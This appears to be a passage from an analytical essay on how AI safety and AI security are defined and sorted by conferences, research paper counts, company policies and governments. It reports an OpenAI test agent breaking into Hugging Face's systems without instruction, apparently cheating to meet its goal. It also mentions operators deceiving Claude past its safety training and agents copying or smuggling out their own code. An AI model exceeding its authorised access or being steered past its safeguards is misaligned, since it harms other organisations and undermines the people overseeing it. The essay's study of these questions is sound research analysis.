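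GTG-1002 also attacked the model in a limited sense, because its operators deceived Claude into ignoring its safety training. Qi and colleagues would call this a security failure even if it had led to no harm. They apply the same reasoning to jailbreaks that get a chatbot to explain how to build a bomb. Such a jailbreak defeats a safeguard even if the instructions are too naive to be useful, which is the reason critics often give for dismissing it. The same method may also work on a later model that gives useful instructions.

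This reasoning doesn't cover a criminal who downloads an open-weight model that never had any safeguards. By Lin and colleagues' definition, AI security hasn't failed, because he didn't attack the model by deceiving, stealing or damaging it. It is hard to call this a failure of AI safety either, because AI safety covers *unintended* harm and the criminal intended the harm. In their examples, Lin and colleagues put the deliberate use of chatbots to write malicious code under security, which follows the intent test but stretches their formal definition.

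The 2025 edition of the International AI Safety Report, which Lin and colleagues quote, avoids this gap by defining AI safety more broadly, to include preventing AI from "being used for nefarious purposes". It limits security to resisting technical interference, such as cyberattacks on the AI system or leaks of its source code. Under these definitions, the criminal with the open-weight model is clearly a safety problem. The drawback is that "AI safety" then includes a large part of ordinary crime prevention.

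Whichever definition people choose, they still have to work out who can prevent the harm. Anthropic could ban GTG-1002's accounts, but once an open-weight model is public, the people who defend a hospital's network are mostly responsible for preventing harm to it.

### An intrusion with no human intruder

In July 2026, an AI agent that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, although nobody had told it to. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July without knowing which language model was involved, and OpenAI said on 21 July that the agent was its own (Willison, 2026).

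Hugging Face couldn't have used the intent test in its announcement, because it didn't know who was responsible or what they wanted. It had little need to, since a company has to find out what an intruder reached and remove its access whatever the motive. By the direction and loss tests, the intrusion was a security matter for Hugging Face from the start.

The direction test makes the Hugging Face breach a safety matter for OpenAI, because its system harmed someone else's. The intent test gives the same answer if only human intentions count. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity professor interviewed in *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), rejects the idea that the agent had gone "rogue". He thinks it did what it was asked to do, and cheated to do so. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, also treated the incident as a question of "AI safety", according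 to *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (Axios, 2026).

Others would classify such agents differently. *For Policy's Sake*, a forum post by a lawyer who works on AI governance, defines AI security as the protection of AI from malicious humans. Yet its list of security problems includes agents that copy themselves or smuggle out their own code, which need not involve a malicious human. Although the list doesn't fit the definition, it does reflect who handles these problems, since the people who isolate computers, restrict access and watch for intruders are usually security specialists.

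Malice matters to the intent test mainly because malicious people adapt, but an AI agent can adapt without malice. If one route to its goal is blocked, it may look for another, unlike a storm or a broken sensor. When an agent breaks into another company's systems without being instructed to, the cause is a safety failure, because the agent pursued a goal in a way its developer didn't intend. To contain such an agent, however, the developer has to plan as if it were an attacker. A record of earlier agents staying inside their limits in 10,000 test runs is some evidence about those agents, but a more capable one may find a way out that none of them tried.

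## Practice: how conferences, paper counts, governments and companies sort these topics

Computer scientists present much of their best work at conferences, and each conference issues a call for papers that describes what its organisers will accept. Security conferences accept papers on most kinds of attack involving AI, provided the paper describes an attacker. Machine-learning conferences accept papers on many of the same attacks, and people who count papers may label these as safety research. AI companies and governments care more about how much damage a model could do, so they often treat hacking with AI as a safety risk.

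### Security conferences ask who the attacker is

USENIX Security, run by the USENIX association, is one of the four major computer security conferences. In the call for the August 2027 meeting, USENIX warns that the chairs may reject a paper without full review if it has no clear application to the security or privacy of computing systems. Its separate guidance for machine-learning papers describes the conference as "a systems security venue". The organisers desk-reject papers outside the conference's scope, meaning they turn them away before any reviewer reads them.

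Papers on data poisoning, adversarial examples, prompt injection, jailbreaks and model stealing are in scope under USENIX's guidance. Authors must supply a threat model that covers the attacker, the parts of the system open to attack, how widely the attack applies and how practical it is. One of USENIX's examples of a suitable paper compares prompt injection attacks and defences. Work that mainly helps a model cope with noisy data is out of scope, because a paper on robustness must consider an adversary who wants the model to fail. A study of stickers that make a car misread a stop sign could therefore qualify, while a study of snow that has the same effect probably would not, even if snow caused more crashes.

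USENIX classifies papers that use AI to attack or protect something else by the problem they address, not by their use of AI. PentestGPT, which uses language models for penetration testing, belongs under systems security. Attacks on a vehicle's sensors probably fit best under cyber-physical systems (computers that control physical equipment), which USENIX lists as a branch of hardware security. AI-run hacking, false laser returns and prompt injection would therefore go to three different parts of the same conference. USENIX's topic list does not include the word "safety".

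The engineers' association IEEE has a similar rule on scope for its 2027 Symposium on Security and Privacy (S&P). In 2026, it listed four machine-learning topics for the symposium: data confidentiality, system integrity and availability, new attacks, and ways to verify security and privacy. It also invited papers on hate, harassment and online abuse, and USENIX has a similar topic. Such abuse, like hacking, involves a hostile person, but it does a different type of damage and doesn't require breaking into anything. So both conferences seem to apply something close to the intent test.

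The *Call for Papers* for ACM ASIACCS 2027, another security conference, discourages papers that focus primarily on machine learning, but the conference has an AI Security track for research on the security and privacy of AI systems. The organisers send papers that use AI to solve a problem in network or web security to the tracks for those subjects, because the reviewers there have the right expertise.

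### Conferences that mix security with safety

In its 2026 call, Hot Topics in the Science of Security (HotSoS), a meeting sponsored by the US National Security Agency, lists "approaches for durable safety alignment" under defending AI systems against adversaries, beside jailbreaks, data poisoning and backdoors. Alignment is the effort to make an AI system's goals and behaviour match what people want. It makes sense to treat durable alignment as a defence, because an attacker can exploit a model that refuses to write malware only until somebody persuades it to comply or retrains it.

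The same call excludes offensive security. A HotSoS submission could cover how to protect a company from AI agents, but probably not how to build better agents to attack one. The meeting takes published papers, works in progress and posters, so its topic list reflects what the organisers want to discuss more than where researchers first publish.

The 2026 IEEE Conference on Secure and Trustworthy Machine Learning (SaTML) invited work on attacks and defences alongside "secure and safe machine learning in practice", privacy, fairness and interpretability. Konrad Rieck, one of the two programme chairs, leads a research group on machine learning and security, according to *SaTML 2026 Conference Contributions*, a page from the German research institute BIFOLD.

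AAAI, a large general AI conference, will have three technical tracks in 2027: a main track, one for social impact and one for alignment. AAAI's *Call for the Special Track on AI Alignment* sets separate deadlines for the alignment track. The linguistics blog Language Log, in *Alignment*, quotes the 2026 call, which asks for research on the risks of capable AI systems and ways to reduce them. The call's first topic is how to model people's differing preferences accurately.

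That aim allows for papers on attacks. A study of why a model drops its safety training when a user poses as a security tester could suit the alignment track, the main track or USENIX Security. But the author has to choose among them before submitting, because AAAI did not move papers between the main and alignment tracks, at least in 2025.

The machine-learning conference NeurIPS is broader still. Its *Call For Papers 2026* begins the subject list with computer vision, language models and robotics, so an author could present an attack on a robot as robotics research. The accepted papers at NeurIPS and its two main rivals, ICML and ICLR, are more informative than the subject lists, and several researchers have counted them.

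### Three paper counts with different boundaries

Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, measured how often researchers in AI safety work with those in AI ethics, who study harms such as discrimination. They collected 102,329 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025, kept those that matched at least one of 114 safety keywords or 102 ethics keywords, and had a language model remove irrelevant ones. They used the remaining 6,442 papers to map who had written with whom. They report that 83.1% of collaborations stayed within either safety or ethics.

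The division is probably less sharp than this figure suggests. The map included only authors with at least two papers, and 51% of them had used keywords from both fields. Roytburg and Miller also concluded that contact between the two fields depends on a few people, because the best-connected 1% of authors lay on 58% of the shortest paths between the fields. But when they shuffled the labels "safety" and "ethics" at random, the figure was still 52.9%, so most of the concentration would exist without any division, because a few authors have far more co-authors than everyone else.

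Their map includes no mainstream security conference. They included SaTML, which had 130 papers, but grouped it with two ethics conferences as a venue specific to ethics and safety. An attack presented at SaTML could therefore count as safety research, while the same attack presented at USENIX Security would be left out of the study. The study can't show whether security researchers are close to either field.

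*Whose Safety?* (Silva and Oduro, November 2026) examines whether AI safety research addresses racism against Black people. It covers 69,290 papers from ten conferences: four on machine learning and AI, three on language technology and three on ethics. A language model read each title and abstract and assigned the paper to safety, ethics, reliability or general machine learning. A second pass removed papers in which safety or ethics was only a side issue. Safety grew from 34 papers in 2020 (0.5% of that year's papers) to 1,282 in 2025 (6.4%), when it overtook ethics. Of the 2,182 safety papers, eight mentioned race in the title or abstract and none named Black communities.

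Silva and Oduro left out SaTML and the security conferences, but about 21% of the safety papers still involve designing an attack, and USENIX might have accepted many of these as security research. Silva and Oduro count adversarial robustness as safety for language models and agents, such as work on jailbreaks, but as reliability for vision models with a narrow task, such as Eykholt's stop sign attack.

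The number of papers counted as safety research depends heavily on how safety is defined. Roytburg and Miller use a broad definition that includes robustness and verification, while Silva and Oduro deliberately use a narrow one based on the policies of AI companies. Silva and Oduro found 4,317 papers that both studies had classified. Of the 2,091 that Roytburg and Miller had called ethics, 81.1% were also ethics in Silva and Oduro's scheme. Of the 1,882 they had called safety, only 27.3% stayed in safety, while 31.0% moved to reliability and 32.1% to general machine learning. Over the whole period, Roytburg and Miller therefore found nearly as many purely safety papers as purely ethics papers (2,874 and 2,959), while Silva and Oduro found about half as many purely safety papers as purely ethics papers (2,182 and 4,226).

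Neither study can show what security researchers publish. In *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research*, Zhang (2026) took 16 reviews of research on AI security and privacy, mostly from security conferences, and labelled the papers they cited as attacks or defences. After removing duplicates, Zhang counted 644 attack papers and 518 defence papers.

| Where the cited papers appeared | Attack papers | Defence papers | Attacks per defence |
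|---|---|---|---|
| Security venues | 189 | 90 | 2.10 |
| AI venues | 332 | 297 | 1.12 |
| USENIX Security | – | – | 3.50 |
| IEEE S&P | – | – | 3.00 |
| NeurIPS | – | – | 0.82 |
| CVPR (computer vision) | – | – | 4.64 |

AI venues published 629 of the cited papers and security venues 279 (the totals in the first two rows), even though the reviews came mostly from security conferences. Researchers publish most AI security work alongside other AI research.

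The overall ratio of attack papers to defence papers depends heavily on which reviews exist. A review of attacks by people who can't see inside the model cites 172 attack papers and 5 defence papers, while a review of defences with mathematical guarantees cites 19 attack papers and 162 defence papers. Before Zhang removed duplicates, the 16 reviews together cited 1.40 attack papers for every defence paper. That figure would be 1.10 without the first review and 1.92 without the second.

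Zhang also warns that the sample may miss work on safety, alignment and governance. Alignment researchers who train models to resist jailbreaks are working on a defence, even if they don't call it one. If the reviews overlook their papers, the shortage of defences is smaller than it looks.

| | Roytburg and Miller | Silva and Oduro | Zhang |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers | 102,329 from 12 conferences | 69,290 from 10 conferences | 1,162 cited in 16 reviews |
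| Mainstream security conferences | None | None | Included |
| SaTML | Grouped with ethics and safety | Left out | Treated as a security venue |
| An altered stop sign | Probably safety | Reliability | An attack in AI security |

### Why attacks are filed under security

The best-documented cause is the required threat model, because USENIX states the rule and can enforce it by desk rejection. The rule is useful because researchers often test attacks that real criminals have little reason to use, as the field records showed, and authors must now explain who would use the attack and why. But it also excludes papers about accidents and papers that treat accidents and attacks as one engineering problem. Some authors may omit accidents to get their papers accepted, but this is an inference from the rule.

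History may explain why these topics are classed as security, but that is only a guess, because both machine-learning and security researchers can claim to have been early. Zhang traces concern about adversarial examples to a 2014 demonstration by Szegedy and colleagues at ICLR, a machine-learning conference. Security researchers were already interested in AI by then. ACM, the computing association, held its 18th workshop on AI and security in October 2025 alongside a major security conference. If the workshop has met every year, it began in 2008.

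Some researchers who worked on these attacks now help run the conferences. Sahar Abdelnabi, who helped introduce indirect prompt injection, is an organiser of S&P 2027. Ivan Evtimov, who worked on the altered stop signs, is a chair of the AI Security track at ASIACCS. An author with a new attack can expect people there to understand it. Authors probably take this into account, although none of the three paper counts included a survey of authors.

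Security conferences also have rules for research that exposes a flaw in a product people are using. Authors submitting to S&P 2027 must tell the product's makers by the time they answer the reviewers' questions, unless the chairs allow an exception. Reviewers can hold it against the paper if they don't. These rules suit a flaw that one company can fix, such as the shared key in Unitree's robots, better than prompt injection, which affects every language model and may never have a complete fix. The rules are documented, but any effect they have on where authors submit is inferred.

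Career incentives are the most speculative cause. Zhang argues that attacks are easier to publish because an attack has to work only once, while reviewers expect a defence to survive many attacks without making the model worse. A university laboratory can often demonstrate an attack with cheap equipment, but a defence may require a company to redesign its hardware. This is a plausible explanation for the ratios in Zhang's table, but Zhang has no data on hiring or promotion. The argument also explains only why security researchers prefer attacks to defences, not why they call the work security instead of safety.

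The submission rules may add some pressure to describe work in the terms a conference's reviewers expect. Authors whose papers S&P rejects normally have to wait a year before trying there again, and USENIX does not let authors resubmit a paper from its first round to its second. An author who misjudges what a conference wants can therefore lose a lot of time.

### Cyber misuse in company policies and international documents

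The companies that build the most capable models sort the subject differently, using frontier safety policies that set thresholds for dangerous abilities and describe what the company must do when a model reaches one. According to Silva and Oduro, these policies focus on three dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; offensive cyber operations; and loss of control over AI. OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra "Critical" under such a policy.

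The International AI Safety Report also counts deliberate harm as a safety problem. It divides risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks, so it includes both criminals who hack with AI and models that fail by themselves. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, puts safety and security in one chapter, called "Safety and Security". Companies that sign the chapter must assess four risks: cyber offence, chemical and similar weapons, loss of control, and harmful manipulation.

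These documents serve a different purpose from a call for papers. Conference organisers need to find reviewers who understand a paper, while a company about to release a model has to consider everything that could go badly wrong. A hospital whose network is down suffers the same damage whether a criminal directed the model or the model acted by itself, so it would be odd for the company to have separate policies for the two cases.

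But the policies cover only part of what security conferences cover, mainly attackers who use a powerful model against someone else. Jamming a satellite receiver or putting a sticker on a road sign doesn't require a frontier model, so limiting a model's hacking ability wouldn't prevent either. Classifying cyber misuse as a safety risk therefore doesn't make attacks on cars and drones an AI safety topic.

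Silva and Oduro object that the policies leave out too much. Most have no threshold for racial discrimination, although NVIDIA's covers unlawful discrimination at scale and Cohere's covers discriminatory outcomes in ordinary use. Silva and Oduro believe the choice of dangers reflects whose suffering the companies regard as catastrophic. A company could reply that its policy is for sudden, very large disasters and that other rules deal with discrimination, but this would be more convincing if those rules could also delay a release.

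Conference research on safety does not closely follow the policies either. Silva and Oduro found that only 28 of 2,182 papers were mainly about control, deceptive models, dangerous abilities or biological risk. Eleven of these evaluated dangerous abilities, the category that would probably include hacking tests. AISI and the AI companies publish many such tests themselves, so anyone following only the conferences will miss much of the best evidence on what models can attack.

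### Two institutes drop "safety" from their names

In February 2025 Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, said its work would not change. This seems to be true for cyber misuse, since the institute has tested models' hacking skills since 2023, first under the "safety" name and then under the "security" one.

That month, Axios' *Untangling safety from AI security is tough, experts say* reported critics' concern that a narrow approach might leave out ethical issues such as biased decisions. Chris Sestito, who runs the AI security company HiddenLayer, doubted that anyone could neatly separate bias from harmful content. He also feared that people would come to see AI safety as censorship, when it includes keeping nuclear secrets out of models.

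Others expected less to change. Dane Sherrets of the security company HackerOne thought some of Britain's safety work was continuing, including efforts to stop AI producing child sexual abuse material. Sestito himself doubted new names would affect regulation much, because he considered everything done so far "largely ineffective anyway".

The American government was more openly hostile to safety regulation. At a summit in Paris that February, Vice President JD Vance said governments should put "pro-growth AI policies" first. The US AI Safety Institute, which was then facing possible staff cuts, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June. When Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced the change, he complained that people had used national security as an excuse for censorship and regulation. This was close to what Sestito had feared.

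The new British name also uses "security" in an unusual way. The experts Axios consulted agreed that AI security means protecting models from outside threats, such as hackers and poisoned data. In AISI's cyber ranges, the model is the attacker, so the institute's best-known tests are not AI security in that sense. The name fits better if "security" means protecting the country from crime and hostile states. A researcher who searches for "AI security" will find both kinds of work mixed together.

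### What the sorting costs

The best evidence that this sorting causes problems is that relevant work is hard to find. *LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security* (Nie, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 100 peer-reviewed papers about agents that do security work, including attacks. The papers appeared in 73 conferences and journals, 58 of which published only one of them. The five security conferences with more than one paper published 16 in total, and four AI conferences published 10. Others appeared at software engineering and military conferences. Someone who read only the leading security conferences, or only NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, would miss most of this research.

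Agents are useful in many fields, so a division between safety and security does not explain all of the spread. But the labels make searching harder. Nie and colleagues excluded papers that mainly study the security of the agents themselves. This is a reasonable way to keep a review manageable, but a reader would need a different review to learn whether agents that find flaws in other software can be hijacked.

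Safety and security researchers are likely duplicating some of each other's work. Silva and Oduro counted 422 safety papers that mainly test models by attacking them, and USENIX invites jailbreak research as security work. The two groups may well be inventing similar attacks under different names, but none of the paper counts compares methods, so the overlap is unmeasured. Some repetition would be useful anyway, since many of the results in this field each come from a single team.

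There is less evidence about how sorting affects funding. Lin and colleagues fear that confused terms lead funders to pay for the wrong research. Silva and Oduro argue that company policies determine which tests people build, and that those tests influence which research gets funded. Both arguments are reasonable, but neither includes figures for grants or budgets. To show that sorting leaves good work unfunded, researchers would need to compare similar projects under different labels.

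Researchers who study misuse and prompt injection separately can also miss a safeguard's side effects. Claude Fable 5.1's filter against hacking, for example, made the coding agent easier to hijack. Anthropic discovered this because it tested the model and the filter together. A team studying only misuse could have reported that the filter worked, while one studying only prompt injection might have tested the new model without the filter.

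Roytburg and Miller recommend joint conference tracks, mixed panels of reviewers and tests that measure several properties of a model at once. They had safety and ethics in mind, but the same measures could help with security. On a mixed panel, however, a reviewer who knows alignment well may not notice an unrealistic assumption about a computer network. ASIACCS sends papers to specialist tracks to avoid such problems.

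An analysis of how OpenAI's agent broke into Hugging Face would be hard to place at a conference. The researcher would have to describe an attacker for USENIX Security, and could perhaps name the agent, since it behaved like one. AAAI's alignment track would suit the question of why the agent pursued its goal by breaking in, but the reviewers might know little about the defences the agent got past. The researcher could satisfy both conferences by writing two papers, but each audience would get only half of the explanation.
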